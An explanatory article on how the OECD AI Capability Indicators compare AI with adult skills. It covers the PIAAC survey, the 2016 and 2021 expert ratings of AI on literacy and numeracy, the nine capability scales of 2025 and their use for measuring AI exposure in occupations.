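# How the OECD AI Capability Indicators measure AI against the adult human population

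## The OECD survey of adult skills and the reasons for comparing AI with adults

The OECD AI Capability Indicators are nine scales that describe what artificial intelligence (AI) can do in terms of human abilities. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries, published them in June 2025 and used them in 2026 to compare AI with the requirements of occupations. They grew out of a narrower exercise in 2016, repeated in 2021, in which the OECD asked computer scientists which questions on its international test of adult skills AI could answer. Large representative samples of adults have taken that test, so anyone who places AI on its scale can also estimate how many adults score above and below AI.

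Benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks that AI researchers use to give models a numerical score, seldom allow such a count. *From PISA to AI*, a 2025 article about the indicators by the OECD project's staff, gives the example of OpenAI's model o1, which scored 0.893 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The article asks whether this score means that AI is ready for use throughout the economy, and which human abilities the model can reproduce, and answers that no one really knows. The score compares o1 with other models, not with workers, so an employment minister cannot use it to work out how many workers do things that AI could also do.

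### Who takes the survey and what it asks

The test is the Survey of Adult Skills, better known as PIAAC after the Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies. It runs about once every ten years. In the latest round, the 2023 survey, the OECD (2024) tested around 160,000 people in 31 countries and economies, and it released the results on 10 December 2024. The two AI studies used questions from the previous round.

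The OECD's *The methodology of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* defines the target population as everyone aged 16 to 65 who lives in the country outside an institution, whatever their nationality or language. Each country draws its sample from a population register or a list of dwellings, which must cover at least 95% of the target population. In countries with registers, the most common gap is undocumented immigrants. An interviewer first asks about education and work, then hands over a tablet for the test, which has no time limit. For most people, software picks harder or easier questions based on their earlier answers, and each person is tested in two of the three skills. The result has little consequence for the person tested, and at the end the OECD asks people how hard they tried.

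The three skills are literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving. The OECD's *The relevance of information-processing skills in rapidly changing societies* defines literacy as the ability to find, understand and judge what is in a written text and to use it for one's own ends. Numeracy is the corresponding ability with mathematical information, from prices to graphs in the news. Adaptive problem solving means reaching a goal when no method is at hand and the situation changes along the way. In one question, the test taker plans a drive to school, the shops and home, then replans when something gets in the way. In 2023, this skill replaced "problem solving in technology-rich environments", which covered handling information on a computer.

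The OECD's *Reporting the results of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* includes a sample numeracy question. The test taker sees a table of the average number of visitors who arrive at each of a zoo's four gates in each opening hour, and has to choose the time slot in which extra staff would shorten the wait most. The table contains no waiting times, so the test taker has to work out how visitor numbers affect the queues, devise a way of using them, and decide between several hours with very similar totals. The question has a difficulty of 280, somewhat above the average adult's numeracy score of 263.

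### The scale and where adults stand on it

For each skill, the OECD places questions and people on one scale from 0 to 500. Questions that fewer people answer correctly are placed higher. A person's score depends on how many questions they get right and how hard those questions are. By convention, someone with a score of 300 has a 67% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 300. In the OECD's worked example for literacy, the same person has a 95% chance at difficulty 250 and a 28% chance at difficulty 350. Difficulty on this scale means difficulty for people, which matters when a machine takes the test.

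To make the scores readable the OECD cuts each scale into proficiency levels, most of them 50 points wide. The cut-off points for literacy and numeracy are the same as in the first round and go back to still older surveys. The OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* contains the share of adults at each level, on average across the OECD countries and economies that took part:

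| Proficiency level | Score | Literacy | Numeracy | Adaptive problem solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below Level 1 | under 176 | 8.9% | 8.6% | 7.7% |
| Level 1 | 176 to under 226 | 17.1% | 16.3% | 21.5% |
| Level 2 | 226 to under 276 | 31.4% | 30.6% | 38.5% |
| Level 3 | 276 to under 326 | 30.9% | 30.6% | 27.3% |
| Level 4 | 326 to under 376 (problem solving: 326 and over) | 10.6% | 12.2% | 5.0% |
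| Level 5 | 376 and over | 1.1% | 1.7% | no such level |

The average literacy score is 260, in Level 2. More than a quarter of adults score at Level 1 or lower in literacy, and fewer than one in eight reach Level 4. Adults who score low in one skill also tend to score low in the others. The OECD's *Do Adults Have the Skills They Need to Thrive* reports that 18% of adults lack basic proficiency in all three skills.

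Some of the literacy questions illustrate these difficulty scores. At 161, below Level 1, the test taker reads a very short text message from a bank to find out how long a code remains valid. At 270, near the top of Level 2, the test taker searches a six-page website, whose page titles offer few clues, to find out how to order a recycling cart. At 362, well into Level 4, the test taker reads an article about pedalling under one's desk and a blog in which four users describe doing it, then picks the statement that one particular blogger and the study's director would both agree with. Most adults would probably fail this last question, though it requires careful reading and no special knowledge.

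A person in the middle of a level answers about two-thirds of that level's questions correctly, and a person at the bottom answers about half. People can also answer some questions above their level. For example, an adult with 250 points in literacy, in the middle of Level 2, answers 40% of the Level 3 questions and 7% of the Level 4 questions correctly. Saying that AI performs "at Level 2" therefore means that its pattern of successes and failures resembles such a person's.

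### Stuart Elliott and the AI and the Future of Skills project

Stuart Elliott, an analyst at the OECD, was the first to use this survey to assess machines. His *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand* (2017) reported on the expert exercise of 2016 and presented it as a first step towards assessing computers on all the skills that people use at work. The OECD then set up AI and the Future of Skills (AIFS), a project led by Elliott in its Centre for Educational Research and Innovation. According to the OECD's project page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, the project seeks to establish which human capabilities will remain too difficult for AI and robotics over the next few decades, and what education most people would need to acquire them. Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education and skills, wrote in the foreword to the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills,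 Volume 1* (2021) that the project was taking the first steps towards a "PISA for AI". PISA is the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, which governments use to compare their school systems. A PISA for AI would be a regular, independent set of tests. In *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, published with the indicators in 2025, the OECD said it planned to begin developing such tests in 2027.

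### The reasons for the comparison

Elliott's first reasons for using this test are that compulsory schooling develops literacy and numeracy in nearly everyone, and that adults use these skills at work and at home. Education ministries therefore have an interest in knowing whether AI can do what compulsory schooling teaches. Most workers use the skills often, but Elliott found that 25% of workers in OECD countries do not use them daily at work. Daily use is also a weak measure of importance. A care worker may read a medication chart every morning and spend the rest of the shift lifting, washing and reassuring people. Elliott acknowledged this limit, noting that many tasks combine literacy and numeracy with common sense, vision, physical movement or dealing with others. The comparison can therefore show that AI matches people in skills that most jobs use, but not how much of any job those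 skills make up.

The strongest reason is that we know how the skills are distributed among adults. If an AI system answers literacy questions about as well as a person with 276 points, for example, the table above shows that 57% of adults score lower. A benchmark score doesn't allow this comparison unless someone has given the benchmark to a representative sample of people. The survey data also cover age and occupation, so researchers can compare AI with particular groups of workers as well as with all adults, as the OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023) notes.

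The adult population behind that 57% is an average of very different countries. Finland's mean literacy score is 296 and Chile's is 218, a gap of more than one and a half levels. In Finland, 35% of adults reach Level 4 or 5 in literacy, compared with 2% in Chile. An AI system that beats the average OECD adult could therefore still score below the average adult in Finland. The scores also depend on the language of the test. The OECD gives the example of a British citizen in France who may do badly in French but read excellently in English. A low score among immigrants can thus reflect difficulty with one language, a limitation with no close parallel in an AI system that works in dozens.

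The OECD's 2025 framework also justifies the comparison with adults by arguing that human abilities are "relatively fixed over time", whereas AI progress can quickly overtake measures that lack a human baseline. The survey can be used to check this, because 27 of the 31 countries and economies in the 2023 round had taken part before. Over the decade, the OECD found significant gains in adult literacy only in Finland and Denmark, and stagnation or decline in most other countries. The weakest tenth of adults lost ground in most countries while the strongest tenth improved. The OECD treats these changes as a serious problem for education policy, but they are small shifts in a baseline for measuring AI. About 10% of adults scored above Level 3 in literacy in the first round and just under 12% did in 2023, although the two rounds cover somewhat different sets of countries and people. Problem-solving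 results can't be compared over time because the OECD replaced the test.

The OECD expects a framework built on human abilities to remain informative until AI surpasses the full range of human performance, but PIAAC does not cover that full range. When the OECD presented the new survey results in December 2024, it wrote that the survey's tasks were ["now well within the reach of modern AI"](OECD).

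 Once a system answers every question, a score can no longer register further progress, just as with a benchmark that AI has overtaken.

The OECD's last reason is that people without technical training can understand the result. Teachers and officials know what sort of person reads at Level 3, so they learn more from "AI reads about as well as that person" than from a score of 0.893. But the comparison can mislead them about what else the AI can do. A person who passes a few dozen test questions can almost certainly do many other things that depend on the same proficiency. The OECD made this point in 2024 to explain why the skills still matter for people when machines can pass the test, and added that it is much harder to infer from a machine's success on a task what else the machine can do. This is equally a reason not to interpret an AI's result as if it were a person's.

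The OECD's 2023 study gave two reasons why a test result can mislead about what AI can do. The first is overfitting, where a system excels on a test but fails on tasks that differ only slightly from it. This can happen with any test, and the OECD attributed it to AI systems being generally narrow and trained for specific tasks. That description fits general-purpose language models less well, so overfitting is now somewhat less of a concern. The second reason applies only to tests for humans, because their designers assume abilities that nearly all humans have. Counting the objects in a picture tests whether a person can count, but for AI it tests object recognition. A question that is easy for humans may therefore be hard for AI, and vice versa.

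### Experts and occupations

Comparing AI with all adults leaves out expert performance, and the survey has few questions hard enough to measure even very good readers. *Characteristics of all items used in the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* lists only eight of the 80 literacy questions at Level 4 and none at Level 5, while numeracy has two at Level 5. The hardest literacy question has a difficulty of 372. The OECD left out harder literacy tasks, such as those with very long or complex sets of documents, mainly because they would have taken too much testing time. This makes sense for a population survey, since about 1% of adults reach Level 5 in literacy, but it means that a perfect literacy score would not show whether an AI system reads like a capable office worker or an outstanding lawyer.

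PIAAC also doesn't measure occupation-specific skills. Elliott explained that its questions resemble tasks that occur in many occupations but are not the actual tasks of any one of them. PIAAC has no questions on managing a classroom of rowdy children, placing a tile on a roof or negotiating a contract, which are the OECD's own examples of what a policy maker might want to know about. An employer considering AI for translation will compare it with translators, and the literacy of the average adult will hardly matter. The AIFS team saw this gap early, and its plans, as the OECD described them in 2023, included using examinations from vocational training to test the skills of particular occupations. The team also planned to use tests from research on animals and small children to measure basic abilities that healthy adults share and AI may lack, such as spatial memory.

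## What experts judged AI could answer on the adult survey in 2016 and 2021

In 2016 and 2021, the OECD asked computer scientists to judge how well AI could do on its adult skills test. It could not test AI directly because developers had no reason to build a system for taking the test. The judgements predate ChatGPT and are now out of date, but the OECD used them to estimate how many adults AI could outperform.

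### How the 2016 panel worked

Elliott brought together 11 computer scientists recommended by other computer scientists and social scientists studying AI's economic effects. Their fields were language processing, reasoning, common sense, computer vision, machine learning and systems that combine these. They included Ernest Davis of New York University, a specialist in common-sense knowledge, and Kenneth Forbus of Northwestern University, who studies reasoning by analogy. According to the OECD's *Changes in AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy between 2016 and 2021*, they met for two days and judged whether AI could solve each question in literacy, numeracy and problem solving, answering Yes, No or Maybe.

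The experts had to base their answers on current techniques, meaning those the research literature already covered well, even if hardly any employer used them. They could also assume that a research team had one year and USD 1 million to adapt these techniques to the test, for instance by training a system on similar questions. A Yes therefore meant that the expert thought a team could probably build a system to answer the question, even if nobody had seen a system do it.

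The OECD's *Assessment of computer capabilities to answer questions*, the results chapter of Elliott's report, compares several ways of combining the experts' ratings. For his main figures, Elliott averaged the ratings for each question, then averaged across questions. For its 2023 report, the OECD recalculated the 2016 results by majority vote. If six experts say Yes and four say No, the question counts as 60% solved under Elliott's method and as fully solved under the majority rule. The majority rule is easier to interpret but ignores the minority. The OECD found that both methods give similar results overall, though averaging shows a smaller improvement on the hardest literacy questions.

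### From ratings to a place among adults

The table compares AI's literacy results, based on the experts' majority vote and excluding "Maybe" answers, with those of the average adult. The adult figures come from the OECD's *Experts' assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy*, and those for the whole test from the OECD's *Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education*.

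| Difficulty of the literacy questions | AI, 2016 | AI, 2021 | Average adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 and below | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Level 2 | 71% | 93% | 68% |
| Level 3 | 48% | 68% | 43% |
| Level 4 and above | 20% | 70% | 20% |
| Whole test | 55% | 80% | 50% |

In the experts' judgment, AI in 2016 performed almost exactly like the average adult on all but the easiest questions. Its score of 55% on the whole literacy test was about halfway between those of adults at proficiency Level 2, who answer 41% of the questions correctly, and adults at Level 3, who answer 67%.

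This helps explain why the OECD's publications place the 2016 result at two different levels. In an October 2017 blog post, Elliott wrote that AI was close to Level 3 in literacy and numeracy, and so at or above the proficiency of 89% of adults. The OECD's 2023 report compares the same AI to adults at Level 2, and more than half of adults are at or below that level. The ratings had hardly changed, but rounding up or down shifted the share of adults AI was said to match or exceed by tens of percentage points.

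### Elliott's conclusion about education

The survey also asks people how often they use the skills at work. Elliott combined these answers with the ratings and found that 62% of workers in OECD countries used the skills daily at a proficiency that computers were close to reproducing. Another 13% used them daily at a higher proficiency, and the remaining 25% did not use them daily.

Elliott expected strong economic pressure to use these computer capabilities over the coming decades, which would reduce demand for workers whose literacy, numeracy and problem solving were no better than a computer's. These workers would become less valuable for many tasks, reducing employment in some cases and wages in others. Elliott doubted that more education, the usual response, would solve the problem, because no country's education system had brought the vast majority of adults above the computer level.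 Even among adults with tertiary education, he reported, only 21% were above it in literacy and 23% in numeracy. The highest national figures for this group were 37% in literacy, in Japan, and 36% in numeracy, in Sweden.

This argument depends on placing AI near Level 3, though that choice mattered less once AI improved. If Elliott had placed AI at Level 2, about 45% of adults would have scored above it in literacy, and a country like Finland, where the average adult reads at Level 3, would have looked like a partial counterexample.

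Elliott cautioned that the study covered only three skills and that most work needs others too. Later OECD figures support this, showing that 36% of workers combine literacy every day with at least five other general skills, such as organising or influencing people, and fewer than 1% use literacy with none of them. Elliott also warned that new production technology often takes a decade or more to spread and sometimes never does. He thought the full economic effects of 2016 computer capabilities would probably take several decades to appear. His percentages estimate how many workers have a certain proficiency, and he did not offer them as a forecast of job losses.

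### The repetition in 2021

Six of the original experts took part again in 2021, and five new ones joined them, mostly on the recommendation of the first group. The OECD dropped problem solving and kept 57 literacy and 56 numeracy questions. The experts had two weeks to rate them in an online survey, then met online for four hours to discuss the questions they disagreed on most. They could revise their ratings afterwards, but none did.

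In 2021, the OECD replaced Yes, No and Maybe with a scale of 0% (AI cannot do it), 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% (AI can do it). Each rating combines an expert's judgement about AI with their confidence in that judgement, so 25% means "probably not". To compare the two years, the OECD counted 0% and 25% as No and 75% and 100% as Yes. It kept the limits of one year and USD 1 million, but told the experts to imagine one system for all the literacy questions and another for all the numeracy questions.

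In literacy, the majority of experts judged that AI could solve 80% of the questions in 2021, up from 55% in 2016. Giving uncertain ratings less weight and counting a Maybe as half a Yes raises the 2021 figure only to 83%. On average, 78% of the experts who gave a definite answer agreed with the majority, though a fifth of all responses were Maybe or Don't know. The evidence is weakest for the hardest questions. The experts reached a majority on only ten questions at Level 4 and above, so one changed verdict would shift the 70% in the table by ten points.

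The increase could have come from a change in the panel, so the OECD also looked at the six experts who took part both times. By their majority vote, AI's literacy result rose even more, from 48% to 85%. The OECD calls the rise in the full panels' average ratings significant, although its p-value of 0.08 is above the usual threshold of 0.05. A real improvement is still the most plausible explanation, since large pre-trained language models such as GPT and BERT appeared between the two exercises.

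The estimate that AI could outperform 90% of adults in literacy follows fairly directly from these ratings. Experts judged that AI could answer 80% of the literacy questions, which is between the 67% for an adult at Level 3 and the 86% for an adult at Level 4. In the first round of the survey, 90% of adults scored at Level 3 or below. The OECD calculated that 59% of workers used literacy daily with proficiency at or below AI's.

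### Why numeracy is a range

For numeracy, the OECD estimated that AI could outperform between 57% and 88% of adults. This range is not a statistical margin of error. It arises because AI's pattern of right and wrong answers did not match any one proficiency level:

- On the easiest questions, the majority judged that AI could solve 67%, while an adult at Level 2 answers 89%.
- On Level 2 questions, AI's 75% fell between the 66% of an adult at Level 2 and the 89% of an adult at Level 3.
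- On harder questions, AI did about as well as an adult at Level 3. It could solve 63% of those at Level 3 and 40% of those above.

If we match AI to Level 2, 57% of adults are at or below its level, compared with 88% if we match it to Level 3. The 88% figure overestimates the share of adults AI could outperform, because AI's result on the whole numeracy test was 66% and an adult at Level 3 scores 74%. The 57% figure is easier to defend, since an adult at Level 2 scores 52%.

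Both figures also depend on narrow majorities. On average, only 62% of the experts with a definite opinion supported the majority view on a numeracy question, and a single vote often decided the result. With a two-thirds majority required, the experts agreed on just 18 of the 56 numeracy questions, compared with 48 of the 57 literacy questions. Five experts thought AI could solve at most about a fifth of the numeracy test, while four thought it could solve at least four-fifths.

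The experts disagreed mainly about what kind of system they were rating. One question shows a salesperson's logbook and asks for the travel expenses of the last trip, which means multiplying the miles by a rate per mile and adding a fixed daily amount. The optimists told the OECD that a team could train a system to answer this with enough similar tables. The pessimists replied that this might work for one question, but that a single system for every table, map, graph and picture in the test would take far more effort. One optimist proposed a set of narrow systems with a classifier to send each question to the right one, but conceded that small changes in the questions could make it fail. Several pessimists had in mind one system that learns from text and images together, which researchers were still developing.

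The effect on the ratings was large. Vasile Rus, a language-processing researcher at the University of Memphis, rated AI at 70% in numeracy in 2016 and 2% in 2021, explaining that he had assumed a much more general system the second time. Forbus's rating rose from 51% to 98%. The whole panel's numeracy rating fell by 14 percentage points over the five years, which the OECD considers implausible. Among the six experts who took part in both years, the rating on Level 3 questions rose from 54% to 93%. Because the direction of change depends on which experts are included, we can't use these ratings to determine how AI's numeracy developed.

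The OECD tried to settle the matter in September 2022 with four specialists in mathematical reasoning, among them Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. It gave them a fuller description of the test and nine sample questions, and asked them to describe a system that could do the whole test. They understood the task in the same way but still gave very different ratings, this time because they treated the year allowed for preparation differently. Three expected AI to be able to solve the test within that year and rated it on that basis. The fourth rated the techniques available at the time, which could not yet solve the test, but agreed that they probably would within a year. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how to answer the question, and the experts' views of AI were more alike than their ratings suggested.

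### The forecast for 2026

In 2016, three of the experts also predicted how AI would do in 2026. They expected it to solve 80% of the hardest literacy questions but only 40% of the hardest numeracy questions. The numeracy figure was lower than the 75% the full panel gave AI in 2016 because these three were the most sceptical about numeracy. In 2021, most of the 11 experts predicted that AI would solve every question in both tests by 2026, and the four specialists in mathematical reasoning agreed.

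The best way to check the experts' forecasts is to give the questions to a model. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the OECD did this with questions from PISA, its test for 15-year-old students. The OECD's *Putting AI to the Test* reports that both GPT versions it tried outperformed the average student in reading. This is good evidence that the literacy forecast was on track, and it is more direct than expert opinion because the models answered the questions themselves. But outperforming the average 15-year-old is easier than solving a whole test for adults, and the result covers only reading.

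By December 2024 the OECD considered the adult survey's tasks easily within AI's abilities, two years earlier than the experts had forecast. The forecast was less certain for numeracy, but current models can do much harder mathematics than the survey requires. If they still fail a question, they are more likely to have misread a picture or chart than to have miscalculated. The 2021 forecast was therefore much closer than the 2016 one, at least for the hardest numeracy questions, and if anything its date was too late.

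### What a test for humans takes for granted

The main objection to both exercises is that they use tests designed for adults, who share abilities that AI may lack. One numeracy question, for example, asks how many bottles are in a pictured package. Most adults find it easy, and the arithmetic is trivial for a computer. Yet the OECD reports that the experts in 2016 gave AI their lowest rating on this question because the packaging hides parts of the bottles, which makes them hard for a machine to recognise.

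Some experts also pointed out that AI could answer certain literacy questions through "shallow" processing, by picking the passage whose wording most resembled the question without interpreting either. A person who finds the right passage has normally understood it, so a correct answer is a fair sign of reading ability in people. According to the OECD, the experts generally agreed that AI could solve most of the survey's questions as isolated problems, but that systems built this way would have no use outside the test. This is a serious problem for the claim that such AI could affect the work of 59% of employees.

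The objection applies more to numeracy than to literacy. In literacy, the questions that were harder for people were mostly harder for AI too, so it makes some sense to place AI on the human scale. The OECD found the same pattern when it grouped the questions by what the reader has to do. AI could solve 94% of those that require finding information, 71% of those that require connecting parts of a text and 44% of those that require evaluating it. The average adult could solve 57%, 43% and 37%. A single literacy level does not show that AI's lead was large in finding information and small in evaluating it. In numeracy, AI did slightly worse on the easiest questions than on those at Level 2, as we would expect if some easy questions depend on vision or common sense. But there were only nine questions in the easiest group, so one or two could account for the difference.

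General-purpose models have since weakened the objection about narrow systems, because they can answer a reading question and also summarise a report or draft a letter. But a good reading score still does not show whether a system can see, move or remember as any healthy adult can.

As a remedy, the experts had suggested listing the abilities that each question requires and rating AI on each of them separately. The OECD decided against this for the 2021 survey because the experts would first have had to agree on the list. Instead, it asked them which parts of a question AI could do. But its wider project took up much the same idea. In the foreword to the project's first volume, published in 2021, Schleicher called information-processing skills "just a small slice of human capabilities", and the volume reviews ways of classifying and testing many others. The project went on to collect expert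 ratings on PISA science questions and vocational examinations, and later turned to benchmarks and competitions, which test AI systems directly.

The nine scales of 2025 came out of this work. They measure vision and object handling as separate abilities, so a system that can't recognise a wrapped bottle is marked down for vision rather than arithmetic.

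## The nine scales of 2025, the ratings of AI and their use for occupations

Three of the nine scales concern perceiving and acting in the physical world: Vision, Manipulation (handling objects) and Robotic intelligence. The other six are Language; Creativity; Problem solving; Social interaction; Knowledge, learning and memory; and Metacognition and critical thinking. Metacognition means keeping track of one's own thinking, such as noticing that one does not know something. Robotic intelligence concerns how well a robot copes with its surroundings, its task and the people nearby. The OECD also drafted a tenth scale, for consciousness, but left it out of the 2025 release.

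Economists who study automation usually divide occupations into tasks. The OECD chose abilities instead, because a modern economy contains thousands or tens of thousands of tasks, and a single task often needs several abilities that AI has to very different degrees. Nine scales are much easier for a minister to follow, but they lose detail and are too broad for evaluating a specific AI application, according to the OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators*.

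### How the experts built the scales

A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales with the OECD over five years, and specialists in each field wrote the individual scales. Kenneth Forbus, who had rated AI in both survey exercises, wrote the Problem-solving scale with Patrick Kyllonen. In late 2024, another 25 researchers reviewed the drafts. Some judged whether the whole framework was comprehensive, and others checked a single scale in their own field.

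Each scale has five levels. Level 1 covers things AI has done for years, such as searching the web by keyword. At level 5, AI reproduces every aspect of the human ability, which the OECD calls full human equivalence. The levels in between differ in what a system can do, not just in how well it scores. On the Language scale, for example, a level 2 system writes grammatical sentences but draws its knowledge from a single collection of texts, while a level 4 system interprets context and works in languages for which little training data exists.

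The 2025 scales order their levels by difficulty for AI, whereas PIAAC orders its levels by difficulty for people. A capability ranks high if AI researchers have struggled to achieve it, even if almost all people have it. For example, the OECD places attracting a waiter's attention at level 4 of Social interaction, but places questions like those on typical standardised tests in mathematics or medicine, which many people fail, at level 1 of Problem solving. So a capability level, unlike a PIAAC score, does not show how many adults perform better or worse than AI.

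Ideally, the OECD would have based every level on a test that both people and AI systems had taken. No such test exists for many abilities, so the experts used whatever evidence they could find, including competitions and studies of individual systems, and filled the gaps with their own judgement. The amount of evidence varies greatly. Language has thousands of tests, and the experts sampled half of the roughly 40 types of task that researchers use to organise the field. Creativity has no comprehensive benchmark. For Social interaction, the experts compared well-known systems on seven dimensions, such as social memory and embodiment. At the upper levels, the experts often had to estimate without solid measurements.

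Expert judgement had made the 2021 numeracy results very unstable, but the experts had an easier job in 2025 because they were judging what existing systems had done rather than what a team might build. However, the OECD now presents one agreed level per scale, whereas the survey studies reported how the experts had voted. Readers can no longer see whether the experts were nearly unanimous or closely divided on a rating, although the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* acknowledges that many researchers may disagree with the ratings.

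### The rule for awarding a level

To reach a level, an AI system must "consistently and reliably possess most aspects" of the capability the OECD describes at that level. In another chapter of the same report, the OECD states a stricter rule, that AI at a given level can simulate all aspects of the capability up to that level.

The Language rating depends on which version of the rule applies. The experts placed large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT, at the threshold between levels 2 and 3. The models had most of what level 3 requires, but they reasoned poorly, made up false information and could not keep learning while in use. The experts awarded level 3. The stricter wording would probably have required level 2, so in practice the rule is "most aspects". The choice is a little awkward because the OECD's short description of level 3 includes "advanced logical and social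 reasoning ability", and the experts listed weak reasoning among the models' failings.

### The Problem-solving scale, level by level

The OECD's Problem-solving scale shows best what the levels mean:

- **Level 1:** Someone has already put the problem into precise terms, such as equations or logical constraints, and AI solves it. Examples are drawing up a schedule and diagnosing a straightforward complaint from test results.
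- **Level 2:** The problem comes in the standard concepts of a field such as physics or medicine. AI has to combine calculation with reasoning about space, time and the ways in which a system could change.
- **Level 3:** The problem comes in everyday words, as in a school word problem, and AI has to translate it into a structured model. This level also covers social and ethical problems, provided that someone describes them directly.
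- **Level 4:** AI has to notice the problem itself in a complex social setting and then work out an approach. It solves everyday common-sense problems and some professional ones in fields like law and journalism, and it learns from experience.
- **Level 5:** AI solves unstructured problems that draw on several fields, involve complicated relations between people and affect one another. It can resolve conflicts and detect bullying. The OECD calls this level aspirational.

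A delivery company with too few vans can illustrate the five levels. A level 1 system finds the best routes once an engineer has entered the vans, parcels and time limits. At level 2, the engineer can describe the depot in standard logistics terms, and the system works out how a delay in one place will spread to others. A level 3 system can start from the manager's rambling email about late parcels. A level 4 system notices, without being told, that drivers are skipping breaks to keep up, and recognises this as a problem. A level 5 system would deal with the resulting dispute, in which employment law, the drivers' health and the company's finances all matter at once.

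The levels differ mainly in how much of the problem a person has formulated beforehand, and much less in how hard the answer is to find. Forbus and Kyllonen chose this order because most of what remains hard for AI is expert knowledge and turning everyday situations into a structured form. Tests for both people and machines often leave out this structuring, since whoever writes a test question has already decided what the problem is.

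AI at the middle of the Problem-solving scale would still be very capable. The OECD imagines AI at this level, level 3, responding to an outbreak of a mosquito-borne disease. The AI recognises the outbreak from scattered data, recommends that authorities declare a pandemic, runs experiments in dozens of robotic laboratories and helps to design a vaccine. People direct the overall effort, do much of the physical work and make the ethical decisions. Recognising an unreported outbreak looks more like level 4, so the scenario may overstate what level 3 AI could do. But it shows that AI could transform medical research long before it reached the top of the scale.

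### The ratings and the systems behind them

The OECD finalised its ratings in November 2024. The table gives them with the systems that the experts had in mind:

| Scale | Rating | Leading or typical systems |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | LLMs such as GPT-4o |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's social robot AIBO |
| Problem solving | 2 | Symbolic planners and model checkers |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero |
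| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | The most advanced LLMs |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | LLMs and related generative AI |
| Vision | 3 | Specialised vision systems |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robotic arms in controlled factories |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and industrial automation |

Each rating is for the best system in its field, so no single system has this whole profile. AlphaZero, a Google program that learned chess and similar games by playing against itself, was rated 3 for Creativity because its strategies surprised human players, but it can't hold a conversation. The experts typically rated LLMs 2 for Creativity because they thought the output stayed too close to the human writing the models had learned from.

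AI's rating of 2 for Problem solving is based on symbolic systems, which apply explicit rules written by people. These systems outperform humans in narrow areas such as logistics planning and checking whether a computer design can fail. LLMs could take in problems stated in everyday language, which is a level 3 ability, but the OECD put them closer to level 1 for the kinds of problems they could handle. The rating of the symbolic systems is debatable, since the scale gives planning and scheduling as examples of level 1.

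An employer who bought access to an LLM in November 2024 therefore got a less capable system than the table's ratings imply. The ratings on the first six scales are 3, 2, 2, 3, 2 and 3. An LLM alone would have scored one level lower on the third and fourth scales and the same on the others. Two systems with the same rating can also have little in common. The OECD gave both GPT-4o and AIBO a 2, but GPT-4o had a strong social memory and no body or sense of identity, while AIBO had a body and a basic identity but was much worse at solving social problems.

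A second limitation of the ratings is that they all fall in the middle, which the OECD calls an indirect consequence of how it built the scales. The experts put what AI could already do at the lower levels and what it could not yet do at the upper levels, so AI was bound to land in between. A group that built scales this way in 2016 would probably also have put the AI of its day around the middle. The OECD staff's statement that AI was "still well behind humans across all scales" therefore partly reflects this design. A rating of 3 does not mean that AI has 60% of human ability, and at the lower levels AI is often already faster and more accurate than people.

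The same level also means different things on different scales. For example, the scales differ on hallucination, the tendency of LLMs to present invented information as fact. On the Knowledge, learning and memory scale, AI overcomes it at level 5. On the Metacognition scale, AI can critically evaluate its knowledge at level 3, but on the Language scale critical thinking does not appear until level 5. The OECD says this is because its experts disagreed about how hard hallucination would be to fix, and that it may need to harmonise the scales.

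### The missing update

The OECD planned a first update for early 2026 and a monthly survey of experts on what AI can do, but no new ratings appear to have come out. In June 2026, the OECD's project page featured a measure of occupations but no revised levels. In July, the OECD still offered the indicators in beta and promised the first full version for later. The published ratings therefore predate OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, "reasoning" models that work through a problem in steps before answering. The experts did consider an early preview of o1, OpenAI's first such model, and found it too brittle for level 3 in Problem solving.

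That verdict is badly out of date for mathematics. Current models solve problems that mathematicians had left open for decades, so placing LLMs near level 1 is no longer defensible for the kinds of problems they can handle. Yet the scale doesn't capture this progress well. A famous conjecture is already stated in standard mathematical concepts, so proving it fits the description of level 2, however hard the proof is. Current models can also start from everyday language, which makes level 3 plausible. But a proof is no evidence that AI can notice an unstated problem among a group of people, as level 4 requires.

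The old rating for robots may be less out of date. Manipulation level 2 already covers robotic arms in tightly controlled factories, so a humanoid robot that packs parts on a production line would not by itself justify level 3. For level 3, the OECD requires robots to work in moderately cluttered and changing surroundings, with objects of varying shape, size and weight. Reliable work in ordinary kitchens would be much better evidence.

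### From abilities to occupations

On 26 May 2026, the OECD published *The OECD AI exposure measure*, which compares AI on all nine scales with the requirements of occupations, not with the measured skills of adults. An occupation's exposure is the extent to which AI could affect it. The comparison produces the AI Capability Gap index, where a low value means that AI is close to the combination of capabilities an occupation requires. The measure is intended to help governments think about the next five to ten years.

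The first step is to decide what level each occupation needs on each scale. In 2025 the OECD set out a method that uses O*NET, a US database of the tasks, working conditions and required abilities of about 900 occupations. People who know the jobs would judge the levels required for a representative sample of occupations and tasks. The OECD would then use AI-based techniques and statistical inference to extend these judgements to the rest, and calculate how far AI falls short. The plan covered both whole occupations and individual tasks, but Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* lists task-level analysis as a possible extension of the 2026 measure, which suggests that the OECD has started with whole occupations.

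The OECD's example from 2025 is a teacher who adapts lessons and materials to students with different needs. It judged that this task requires level 5 in Language, to give clear instructions and feedback to students from different backgrounds. It also requires level 5 in Social interaction, to build rapport and respond to emotional cues, and level 4 in Problem solving, to work out what is keeping a student or group from understanding. Subtracting the ratings of AI gives the following gaps:

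| Scale | Required level | AI in November 2024 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Social interaction | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Problem solving | 4 | 2 | 2 |

This subtraction illustrates the idea and is not the OECD's own calculation. The OECD calls the required levels tentative, and they may be too high, since level 5 in Social interaction includes "unlimited, adaptive social memory", which no teacher has.

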